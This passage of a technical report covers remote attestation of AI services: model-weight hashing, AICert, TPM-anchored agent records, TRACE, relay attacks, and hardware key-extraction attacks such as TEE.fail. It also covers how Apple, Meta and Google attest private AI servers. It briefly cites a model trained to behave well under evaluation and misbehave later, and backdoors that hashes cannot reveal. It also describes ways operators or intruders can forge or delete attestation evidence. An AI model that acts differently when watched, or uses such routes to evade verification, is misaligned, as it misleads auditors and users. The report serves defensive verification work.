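The loading program has to hash the same bytes it sends to the GPU. If it hashes the file on the host's disk and then reads it again, the host can supply model A the first time and model B the second. The program should copy the weights into protected memory and hash them there. Containers carry a similar risk, so the virtual machine in NVIDIA's design pulls and unpacks them inside its own encrypted memory.

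A quote covers only what the server had loaded when it gave the quote. If server 7 loads model A at 09:05, gives a quote at 09:06 and switches to model B at 09:30, the 09:06 quote still shows only A. The loading program should therefore make a new record whenever it loads a model, and refuse requests until it has a receipt for that record. The approved software must also offer no other way to load a model, such as through an administrator's login.

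Some harmless changes produce a different hash. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, and Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on models in four number formats. If the auditor tested the full version of model A and the provider serves a compressed one, the hashes won't match, and the two versions may also behave slightly differently. The simplest remedy is to audit the exact files the provider will deploy.

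The auditor also has to decide which files must be measured. An adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. So can a new system prompt, or the removal of a filter that blocks harmful answers. A provider that measures only the main weights file can therefore pass the check while serving something quite different from what the auditor tested. The approved list should cover every file and setting that affects the answers.

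### AICert and the origin of the weights

Auditors may also want to know how a provider produced the weights, for example to check that it didn't train on copyrighted material. With ordinary software, a reviewer can repeat a reproducible build and compare hashes. Aguirre and Millet point out that this generally fails for AI models, because training twice with the same code and data can give different weights, and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway.

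Their alternative is to have a TPM sign a record of the training while it happens. The resulting program, AICert, works in the following order, according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*:

1. The machine boots from a fixed disk image that anyone can inspect, and the TPM records each stage.
2. AICert downloads the base model and the other inputs, hashes them, and extends the hashes into PCR 14.
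3. It trains the model, hashes the resulting files, and extends those hashes into PCR 8.
4. It requests a quote over the registers, signed with a key that the cloud provider vouches for.

AICert also checks the containers it uses. It records each image's internal identifier, which stays the same when Docker, the container software, reloads the image. It can't rely on the usual registry hash because Docker drops that hash when it saves an image locally.

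AICert automatically compares the boot registers with known values, but it has none for PCRs 8, 14 and 15, so users must compare those hashes themselves even after a successful check. Mithril Security has them use SHA-1 for some inputs, but researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017. A dishonest developer could therefore prepare a harmless data set and a harmful one that both pass. The record's figure for computing power comes from the training program, not from a hardware meter.

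Aguirre and Millet call AICert a proof of concept. In July 2024 it covered only fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and it needed public data and a Microsoft Azure account. Nobody outside the project had audited it. It could not yet detect poisoned models or data, which Aguirre and Millet list as future work. It is therefore inaccurate to say, as they do, that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the base model already has a backdoor, AICert will record the model's hash as usual.

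In the hospital's case, the auditor can trace the running model back to its training data if the output hash in PCR 8 of the AICert record equals the weights hash in the serving record, which server 7 measured when it loaded the model. If the provider compresses the weights between training and loading, the hashes won't match, and the auditor can't trace the model unless the provider records the compression in the same way.

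### What the model hash proves

A matching hash proves that the measured files are identical to the ones the auditor examined. If the loading program and the machine are sound, it also shows that the server loaded those files. The hash alone does not show how the model will behave. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about software in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), arguing that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

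The hash is therefore only as useful as the audit. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to behave well during evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour later. If model A has been trained that way, the provider can deploy the approved weights and every hash will match, but the hospital will still get a model that doesn't behave as the audit report describes.

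Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the same distinction to single answers. A public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications wants to keep its scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't write to please the model. Applicants want proof that the agency applied its declared rules. In the proposed design, the agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rules, prompt and software, and places it in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. For each application, a protected virtual machine then signs a bundle with these items:

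- hashes of the original file and of the cleaned text, from which the agency has removed hidden instructions
- a hash of everything the model received
- the model's output and its hash
- the measurement of the virtual machine, with the processor's report
- a time from an outside authority

The cleaning takes place outside the protected machine, where the agency could drop an inconvenient paragraph from an application. An auditor can catch this by cleaning the original again and comparing the hashes, provided the cleaning method always gives the same result. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and prefers that an independent body hold it. Even then, the bundle would prove only that the agency applied its rules consistently, so a biased model or a badly designed scoring rule would still pass every check.

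### Joining an agent's actions to the machine's state

Operators keep records of what their AI agents do, such as sending a payment or changing a file. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard signed format for these records, which can then go into a SCITT log. The format covers messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. But a signature on a record proves only which key signed it. If the operator replaces the model or switches off a safety filter, the altered software can use the same key to sign a well-formed record.

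Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and wants to add the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder. The design hashes an action's outcome together with a verifier's nonce and puts the hash in the field of a TPM quote that normally holds the nonce. A register in the same quote holds the model's measurement. If someone later changes the recorded outcome, it no longer matches the quote.

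Sokolov tried four cases on one computer with a software TPM:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different model measurement in the register | Valid signature, but the registers did not match the approved values |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine quote | Rejected |

These results show that the parts can work together, but they provide little evidence about a real deployment because the test used an artificial agent record and a made-up number instead of the hash of a model file. The test also put the model's measurement in PCR 3, which ordinary servers already use for driver configuration, so a real system would need a different register.

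The design checks separately whether someone authorised the action and whether the machine was in its approved state, instead of combining both into a single pass or fail. The most informative result is an action that looks properly authorised in the agent's record but came from a machine with the wrong model.

The quote does not prove that the model produced the outcome. A TPM signs whatever number a program supplies in that field, so any program with access to the chip could submit the hash of an invented action. The verifier has to rely on the measured software to submit only hashes of real actions. An auditor usually can't check by rerunning the model, because most models choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that repeating an output would require a record of the random number generator's state and identical calculations, and that GPUs can round numbers differently from one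 run to the next.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to make records like these portable between companies. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* defines a single signed record, formatted as an Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for claims about a device or program. Besides a version label and the time of issue, the record has the following fields.

| Field | Contents |
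|---|---|
| subject | The agent's identity |
| model | The model's supplier, name and version, and a hash of its weights |
| runtime | The type of protected hardware, its measurement, and an address for reference data |
| policy | A hash of the rules in force, and whether the system enforced them |
| data_class | How sensitive the data was |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls, and their number |
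| build_provenance | Who built the software, and its hash |
| appraisal | A verifier's verdict, and the policy behind it |
| transparency | The address of the record's entry in a public log |
| cnf | The public key for checking the record's signature |

On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern TRACE, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE contributed. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it. OPAQUE (2026) said that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. TRACE's software library had about 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often download the same package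 many times.

AgenTrust's backing is stronger than its working system. The project labels version 0.1 a draft and warns that it may change in incompatible ways. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), written by the project's leader, gives a candid account of what existed at the end of July. The software then consisted of a program that checks agents' tool calls. It can run in a confidential virtual machine, and it records which tools an agent called, how the rules applied to each call, and which rules the program had loaded. Anchoring each record in a transparency log was still in progress, and support for confidential GPUs had yet to be added.

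The checking program doesn't run the model. The specification's example record names one of Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights Anthropic does not give to customers, so a customer's program could not hash them. Anthropic would have to attest its own servers and supply the hash. Until a model's host does this, the weights field in a TRACE record is only a claim, and an auditor can't use the record to determine whether the provider deployed model A.

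Until log anchoring works, an operator can also delete an unfavourable TRACE record and hand over the rest, as the provider could with its quotes from the weekend in March. The program makes one record per session by default, so deleting a single record could remove the record of an entire session. The program also misses any call an agent makes directly to a tool, unless the network blocks them.

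A reader of a TRACE record should check its settings before its verdict. AgenTrust lists a mode that lets forbidden calls through and only logs them, and a test mode that signs records without hardware proof. The program treats an attestation as current for 24 hours unless the operator changes the limit. The record's list of tool calls gives each tool's name, the sensitivity of the data and the decision, but not the contents of the call. So if an agent sent a secret number to a stranger, a TRACE record, unlike CORDE's ledger, would show only a permitted web request.

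### Permanent records and trustworthy answers

Permanently recording an AI system's training data and answers on a blockchain does not make the system trustworthy, though some companies suggest it does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), lists this claim among its misconceptions. Suppose a public ledger records that model A received a question and gave a particular answer. Nobody can alter the entry, but the operator may have used model B or written the answer by hand. Even if model A did produce the answer, it may be wrong.

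Records of training data have the same weakness. An entry listing the data does not prove that the developer used it. Even a correct list would not be enough to predict the model's behavior, which also depends on the training method. Allen and colleagues add that there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor, even for someone who has the weights.

Attestation addresses part of this criticism. If a measured program loads model A and signs its output inside protected hardware, the operator cannot substitute model B without defeating that hardware or exploiting a flaw in the approved software. Model A itself may still be unreliable, and a record of its hash does not show whether it is.

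Allen and colleagues do see a use for publishing the hashes of openly available models, because people who download a model can then confirm that their copy is unmodified. Anchored records of loaded models are similarly useful when an audit has missed something. If researchers find a backdoor in model A in December, the provider's records will show which servers had loaded it and on which dates, so the hospital can work out which of its past answers to check again.

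## Failures that an external record does not repair

An external anchor preserves a statement but doesn't make it true. If a server's firmware reports a false measurement, the log will hold it with a reliable date and the signatures of several witnesses. A customer who sees the receipt may then trust the record too much, because the witnesses did not examine its contents.

The provider with 1,000 servers could build everything described so far and still suffer these failures:

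| Failure | What an auditor sees | What the anchored record is worth | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware records a false measurement | A log and a quote that match | It preserves the false value | An independent check on the firmware |
| An event has a false description | A measurement that doesn't belong to its label | The measurement is good and the label is not | Look up measurements and ignore labels |
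| Someone takes over the machine after boot | Nothing, until a program re-measures the machine | It shows how the machine started | Repeated measurement, in the right order |
| Evidence comes from another genuine machine | Valid evidence about the wrong machine | It describes a machine that never handled the data | Tie the evidence to the encrypted connection |
| The host clones a virtual TPM | Two histories under one key, if both copies report | It may describe either copy | New keys at every start |
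| Someone extracts a hardware signing key | Quotes that pass every check | Only records from before the theft keep their value | Revocation, and a list of accepted machines |
| A malicious release goes into the log | An approved release | It proves who published the release and when | Source review and a reproducible build |
| Nobody reads the log | Nothing | It helps only after someone has another reason to look | A named monitor with a duty to report |

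### Measurements that were false from the start

If someone alters the first code that a server runs, that code can report approved values for whatever it loads. Keylime's developers describe one safeguard, the baseboard management controller. This is a small separate computer inside the server that loads the firmware and lets only authentic versions run. It protects a provider against intruders, but it gives less protection to a hospital that distrusts the provider, because the provider's staff normally administer the controller too.

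Uncompromised measuring code can also leave something out. A host passes each virtual machine a set of tables that describe its hardware, and these contain short programs that the guest's kernel executes. The BadAML attack, which researchers demonstrated in 2025, uses such a program to read and change the guest's protected memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, Google Cloud supplies the tables through an unmeasured interface. Intel's TDX firmware can measure the tables once they are installed, but Google publishes no signed values to compare the measurements with. A confidential virtual machine could therefore run code from the host even though its launch measurement and kernel are approved. Customers should ask whether the guest measures these tables and which values to expect.

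Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found AMD used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor behaves. A host could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP, so an auditor can't rely on a launch measurement from an affected processor.

False labels are less serious. The hash of each event doesn't cover its label, but a hash of the whole event log does. Anchoring the log's hash therefore proves that nobody changed the labels after filing, though not that they were correct. An investigator who searches the archive by a kernel's name will miss a boot that the provider mislabelled, but will find it by searching for the kernel's measurement.

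### Attacks after start-up

*Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) starts from the fact that measurement can detect corruption but cannot prevent it. Server 7 may start clean at 09:02 and be compromised by an intruder at 11:00. The 09:02 record is still accurate, but it no longer describes the software that answers the hospital. Running the service in a confidential virtual machine does not prevent this because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, Linux inside one is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux running directly on a server.

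Measuring the running system again shortens the gap, but the order of the measurements matters. In Rowe's example, a network gateway admits a computer only if it has passed a virus scan. The gateway also needs measurements of the virus checker and the kernel to establish that the scan is trustworthy.

| Order of measurement | What an intruder must do to hide malware |
|---|---|
| Checker and kernel first, then the scan | Corrupt one of them in the short time between its measurement and the scan |
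| Scan before the checker's measurement | Corrupt the checker at any earlier time, and restore it before its measurement |
| Scan before the kernel's measurement | Corrupt the kernel at any earlier time, and restore it before its measurement |

With the first order, the intruder's only other choice is to corrupt the component that measures the checker or the kernel. Rowe's "recent or deep" theorem generalizes this. If a system measures its deepest components first, an intruder can corrupt a component undetected only by recently corrupting something it depends on, or by corrupting something deeper. Measuring the kernel every hour therefore forces an intruder to work quickly or attack a better-protected layer, but it doesn't make server 7 safe.

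A TPM quote doesn't always show the order in which measurements were made. If two measurements go into separate registers, a single quote over both looks the same whichever came first. Rowe proposes a way of combining measurements that preserves their order. The provider could also take a quote after each stage, which would show the order because the nonce in each record already contains the hash of the previous record.

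Programs can append invented entries to Linux's log of file measurements, so an intruder could replace a file and then add an entry suggesting that the approved version had been restored. Keylime's developers therefore warn against treating the log as a guarantee of a file's current state.

### Evidence from another genuine machine

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, distinguishes three attacks that people often confuse when describing attestation. In a replay, an attacker presents old evidence from the same machine. In a relay, the evidence is fresh but comes from a different, genuine machine, such as the clean server that answers for a production server. In a diversion, the attacker holds the attestation key of any machine in the world and redirects a customer's connection to a compromised machine.

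Relay and diversion both threaten attested TLS, in which a customer's software uses attestation to check that its encrypted connection ends inside an approved machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found diversion attacks on Intel's protocol for this, RA-TLS, and on a draft internet standard. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzed products that send attestation evidence during the handshake, when the two sides agree on encryption keys. It used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, to examine seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and found that none prevented relay. A customer's software could verify a genuine server and then send its prompts to a different machine, and the attacker would not need physical access to either.

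The researchers told the vendor about the flaw in October 2025. It received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The general technology press covered it in July. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* named Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems.

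| Affected system | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published one notice in March and two critical ones in August |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published notices in July and August, but remains vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |
| Meta's AI system | Updated its specification, but remains vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |
| Privasys | Published seven notices and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |
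| Shared code from the Confidential Computing Consortium | The project archived it on 22 July |
| Draft internet standard for attestation in TLS | Its authors withdrew it on 23 July |

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published notices, three of them critical. There are fewer separate flaws than notices because the first Cocos AI problem appears in three databases.

Cocos AI, Contrast and Meta's design include the server's public key in the evidence, so a relay attack also requires the matching private key. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that relay is then mainly a physical threat, assuming that only a physical attack can leak the key. Sardar and colleagues list other ways it can leak, including faulty software and weak random numbers. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. This flaw is a good reason not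 to rely on Sakurai's assumption, especially when a remedy exists.

The remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value derived from the finished connection's secret keys. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, although work on a formal proof was still under way. Servers that must attest repeatedly need attestation after the handshake anyway.

An anchored record doesn't expose a relay. The log entry accurately describes the genuine machine, but the hospital's prompts go to another machine that isn't in the log. The key server is better protected against a relay, because someone who only forwards a quote can't decrypt the model key without the genuine server's private key.

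### Cloned virtual TPMs

If a malicious hypervisor clones a virtual machine and both copies file a record with the same predecessor, a log that accepts only one record per predecessor will reject the second. But if only one copy files records, the log shows a single unbroken history, and the host can answer attestation requests for the other copy with quotes from the recorded one. The copies may even generate identical keys if the host duplicated the state of the random number generator.

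Tying a virtual TPM to the processor's report does not by itself distinguish two copies, so Keylime's developers recommend also tying each quote to one instance. This is easier if the virtual TPM creates new keys at every start, because each newly launched copy then needs its own enrolment. For ordinary virtual machines, a customer can at least compare the endorsement key with the cloud provider's list. Google Cloud, for example, supplies the key for a given machine on request.

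### Signing keys taken out of the hardware

Every quote and report depends on a signing key staying inside its chip. In 2025 and 2026, researchers obtained attestation keys, or the secret behind them, from Intel and AMD server processors. The three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

The underlying weakness is that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call this a step back from Intel's earlier protection for PCs, which Intel gave up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

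| Attack | Affected products | Access required | Effect | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Forged SGX quotes | Out of scope, and no CVE planned |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX on the same processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, with a part costing under €50 | Reading and changing protected memory | Out of scope for both companies |
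| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system, for under $1,000 | Forged Intel quotes, and keys stolen from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope for both companies |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC processors | Software control of the host | Reading and changing protected memory, and forged reports | A CVE with a severity of 5.9 |

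SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the parts for WireTap are easy to buy second-hand. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes (Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025) to about 15 (the Ritual employee's essay). Fabricked needs no equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says it lets a malicious cloud host work silently, which matters more to a customer than the moderate score suggests.

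TEE.fail bears most directly on AI services. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as up to date. They used it to forge the processor's evidence and presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. A web interface for a language model passed both checks while running without any protection. The researchers did not need an NVIDIA key, because the GPU's evidence was genuine. Having the approved software request the GPU's report does not help, because an attacker with the Intel key can forge the evidence that this software is running.

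The provider can make such borrowing harder by listing each GPU's identity key in the server's enrolment record. A report from a GPU in another computer would then fail, although the provider could still borrow reports from its own registered machines.

AMD processors suffered a deeper failure in May. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's third-generation server processors, that extracts the seed behind the chip's attestation key. The key depends on both the chip's secrets and the firmware version, so a firmware update normally produces a new key. An attacker with the seed can derive the new key too, so a report of current firmware no longer shows that the chip is sound.

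In a less well-documented case, Unmitigated Risk says that someone extracted Intel's SGX Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor in March 2026. It does not say what access the extraction required or what Intel's response was. Gemini Lake is a family of low-power PC chips, so the extraction alone is not evidence that keys in Xeon servers have leaked.

### What the manufacturers advise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's position on physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it plans no mitigations. Intel says that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against Battering RAM. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates could not fix the memory encryption in current processors.

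Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the customer trusts whoever guards the servers. The hospital doesn't trust the AI provider, which can open any servers it owns. If the provider rents servers from an unrelated cloud company instead, its staff probably have no physical access to them. Rented servers can therefore give the hospital better evidence against the provider, but the hospital must then trust the cloud company.

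The likelihood of a covert attack in a guarded data centre is debatable. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, says that maintenance staff or a government could carry one out without leaving a trace. The Ritual employee considers interposers conspicuous because someone has to bring the equipment past guards and install it, and several people would know. The essay treats a quiet legal demand to the cloud company as more likely. An auditor should consider both physical evidence and staff accounts, since staff may remember a visit that left no trace on the server.

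### Showing who controls a machine

Because updates cannot stop these attacks, researchers and manufacturers have turned to proving which organisation controls a machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer and issues its own certificate containing it. A customer performs the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server cannot use it to impersonate a machine in the organisation's data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the attacker's chip. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel evidence.

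| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD | Apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Tied to Intel's identifiers and tools |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Any with a suitable identifier | Registration can require a visit to the machine |

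The first three schemes help the hospital only if someone other than the AI provider vouches for the servers. Proof of Cloud comes closest to an external anchor. Its members keep a signed, append-only registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Sakurai objects to the cost and the central database, but a customer that distrusts a machine's owner wants several organisations to check the machine.

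Machines also change owners. TEE Anchor lets an organisation revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a machine, without waiting for the chip maker. Under Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches it.

The provider's enrolment log already gives some of this protection. If customers accept only the keys of the 1,000 registered servers, a key stolen from an unrelated machine can't be used against them. The log is the kind of list Chuang and colleagues recommend, provided the listed machines are in a secure location.

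### Malicious releases and unread logs

A provider can sign a release that copies prompts, submit it to the log and run it on every server. The measurements will match and the receipts will be valid. The log only prevents the provider from later denying that it published the release. Someone who can read the source still has to find the code that copies prompts.

Outsiders can't match some of the software beneath a cloud customer's own to its source code. A Ritual employee notes that Google publishes signed firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but not the source, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the build. An auditor can confirm that Google meant to run that firmware but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Microsoft has published the source of OpenHCL, the layer that contains Azure's virtual TPM, but offers no reproducible build that would tie the running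 copy to it. A provider that uses either cloud should list these components as trusted but not reviewed.

A release may go unnoticed even though anyone could have questioned it. Suppose the provider logs a build that copies prompts on 4 April, and nobody looks at the log until a newspaper reports a leak in October. Every component worked, but the hospital's data was exposed for six months. With two releases a month, one reviewer can look at each new release entry, and a program can easily check the boot records, which average 33 a day.

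The provider's contract with its customers should specify who reads the log, how soon they must report a problem, and to whom. The auditor can test this by having the provider log a harmless, unscheduled release without warning the monitor, then timing the response.

Revocation also depends on verifiers having a current revocation list. After TEE.fail, Intel revoked the key used in a public demonstration that produced forged quotes on request, and told verifiers to fetch a list newer than 9 November 2025. A verifier with an older copy would still accept the forgeries. The sample checking program that came with the demonstration contained an older copy.

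### What a dated record is worth after a key leaks

Suppose an intruder steals server 7's signing key on 10 June. The intruder can then sign a quote with any measurements, clock reading and reset count, and label the file "12 March". An auditor who finds a quote signed with that key in the archive, without independent evidence of its date, cannot tell whether the server or the intruder made it.

The thief cannot have made a quote with a receipt from 12 March, because the log held the quote's hash three months before the theft.

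| When the key was stolen | Quote with a receipt from 12 March | Quote without a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Predates the theft | Could be a forgery |
| February, but discovered in June | Could be a forgery | Could be a forgery |
| Unknown | Depends on other evidence about the theft | Could be a forgery |

Once the manufacturer revokes the key, an automatic check against the current revocation list will reject every quote the key signed, including the genuine one from March. The provider should therefore anchor the revocation list in force at each boot, along with the attestation policy. The auditor can then see that the key had not been revoked in March and use the receipt to decide whether the later theft affects that quote.

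An external record does not protect against a forged quote if the signing key was secretly stolen before the quote was logged. The date a theft is discovered is only the latest date it could have happened. If the thief had the key in February, a forged quote could have entered the log on 12 March with a valid receipt. The date researchers publish an attack doesn't show when it was first used either, because someone else may have found it earlier.

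The provider is the hardest case because it may have had sole access to the server since delivery. It could extract the key before enrolment and file forged records on schedule for years. A receipt stops the provider from backdating records after a complaint, but it doesn't expose forgeries filed on time. The auditor needs other evidence that the key was safe in March, such as a cloud company's records of who opened the server, or a tamper-evident seal that an outsider inspected in April.

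The provider can also avoid depending on one key. If each record contains a quote from a physical TPM as well as the processor's report, someone who has stolen only the processor's key cannot forge the whole record. Both signatures must be compulsory, and enrolment must list both keys under the same server, or the thief could use a quote from another machine's TPM. Sakurai warns that TPMs have their own weaknesses, and reports published timings of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM's quote and 550 for a physical one's, a trivial delay for a server that restarts once a month.

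### Tracing software later found vulnerable

A provider can search its event logs for boot software later found to be vulnerable, just as it can search its records for a backdoored model. If researchers disclose a serious bootloader flaw in November, the provider might find that 340 servers ran that bootloader between 3 April and 19 September, and that 25 of them handled the hospital's prompts. It would then send the hospital a list of those 25 servers.

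Without an anchor, the provider could drop the most embarrassing servers from the list before sending it. If the entries are anchored, an auditor can count those from the months in question, ask the provider to open each one, and treat any the provider cannot open as affected. The list identifies the servers that were exposed to the flaw, but an auditor cannot tell from it which of them an attacker used.

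The same search works for hardware if the records include the processor's report. After the attack on EPYC Milan, a provider could list every confidential virtual machine that had run on one of those processors, and an auditor would know which old reports need support from a second signature.

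## Judging deployed AI services

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service that promises to keep users' data even from the company's own staff. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. All three send private data to servers that the user cannot see, so an auditor can ask the same questions about each:

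- What does the company log?
- Who keeps the log?
- Who checks a server before the user's data goes to it?
- Does anyone record individual boots?
- What can outsiders inspect?
- What happens when a check fails?

### Apple's log of releases

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, using servers with its own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company commits to publishing the measurements of all code on these servers in an append-only transparency log. A device sends a request as follows:

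1. It asks for servers, and a load balancer that does not know who the user is returns a small group of them.
2. It checks that each server has a valid certificate and that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

Suppose an Apple engineer starts a server with a release that copies users' prompts and is not in the log. Devices will not encrypt anything for that server, so it gets no readable prompts. If the engineer logged the release first, devices would accept it, but nobody could then remove the entry without detection. Apple has promised to publish the software behind every entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out. A release logged on 4 April could therefore run until 3 July while outsiders had only its hash. The log lets outsiders discover a malicious release,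 but perhaps not in time to stop it.

Apple publishes the complete software image of every production release of Private Cloud Compute, including start-up firmware that it normally encrypts, and researchers can check each image against the log. Anyone can also run the software on a Mac with an Apple chip, using the tools that accompanied Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* in October 2024. But Apple promised source code only for some security-critical parts, so reviewers must examine most of the system as compiled code and can't rebuild it to compare hashes.

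Apple itself publishes the log, and the 2024 announcement names no outside keeper or witness. It compares the log's structure to the one that protects iMessage contact keys, in which removing an entry leaves evidence. That structure does not by itself prevent a split view.

### Apple's control over the hardware

Apple addresses false enrolment by requiring inspections before a server gets a certificate. At the factory, staff photograph the components at high resolution, then seal the server and activate its tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using records from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company watches. The server then gets a certificate for keys held in its security processor.

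Apple (2026) has also published a SOC 3 report, a public audit report on a company's controls, about the system that provisions these servers. It covers May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor can use it as evidence that Apple follows its procedures, but not of what a particular server ran on a particular day.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still break into one server, and limits what the attacker would gain. An outside company relays requests to hide the user's network address, and only a few servers can read each request. An attacker who controlled one server would get a small share of the traffic and could not choose whose prompts arrived.

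The 2024 design doesn't publicly record each server start, but it makes an unrecorded boot less useful to an attacker. The security processor picks new random keys for the data volume at every restart and never stores them. If someone restarts a server into altered software, that software can't read what the server wrote to the volume before the restart, and devices won't send it anything new. Someone trying to copy prompts over a weekend, as described earlier, would get none as long as the hardware and the devices' checks worked.

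### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in their confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only releases it has approved.

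| Threat | Apple's measure on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| A compromised host attacks the confidential virtual machine | The host's firmware and operating system count as trusted components and must meet the same transparency rules as the guest |
| Someone adds a doctored server to the fleet | An append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service |
| Someone steals one manufacturer's signing key | Attestation of the most sensitive components relies on at least two manufacturers |
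| An attacker breaks into the program that handles requests | A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys |

Customers of an ordinary confidential virtual machine attest the guest and treat the host as hostile. Apple considers this insufficient because a host with privileged access might still learn something through side channels. Google Cloud says it has built an open-source host stack with Apple, so outsiders should be able to examine a layer that cloud providers usually keep private.

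Requiring two manufacturers, like pairing a TPM quote with the processor's report, means that an attacker needs more than one stolen key. Apple doesn't name the pairs. If the second signature comes from Titan, users are well protected against an outside thief but less so against Google, which makes Titan and has physical access to the Intel processors. Users would then depend on Google not to combine its control of Titan with that access.

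Like the 1,000-server provider's enrolment log, the hardware ledger determines which machines belong to the fleet. Apple does not say in its post whether outsiders can read the ledger. If only Apple can, the ledger protects Apple against a tampered delivery, but researchers can't use it to check that a key belongs to a listed machine.

The post promises published binaries, as before, and access for researchers to live servers in a research mode through Apple's bounty programme. It also says that the service would gradually gain its full protections over a summer preview. An auditor should therefore ask which protections were active on the date in question, because a request sent in June may have had fewer than one sent in the autumn.

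### Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A machine called the Orchestrator receives the user's request and passes it to others, called Predictors, that run the models. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), Meta sends a hash of each component to Cloudflare, which adds it to a log and returns a signature with the time.

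| What Meta logs | What researchers can obtain |
|---|---|
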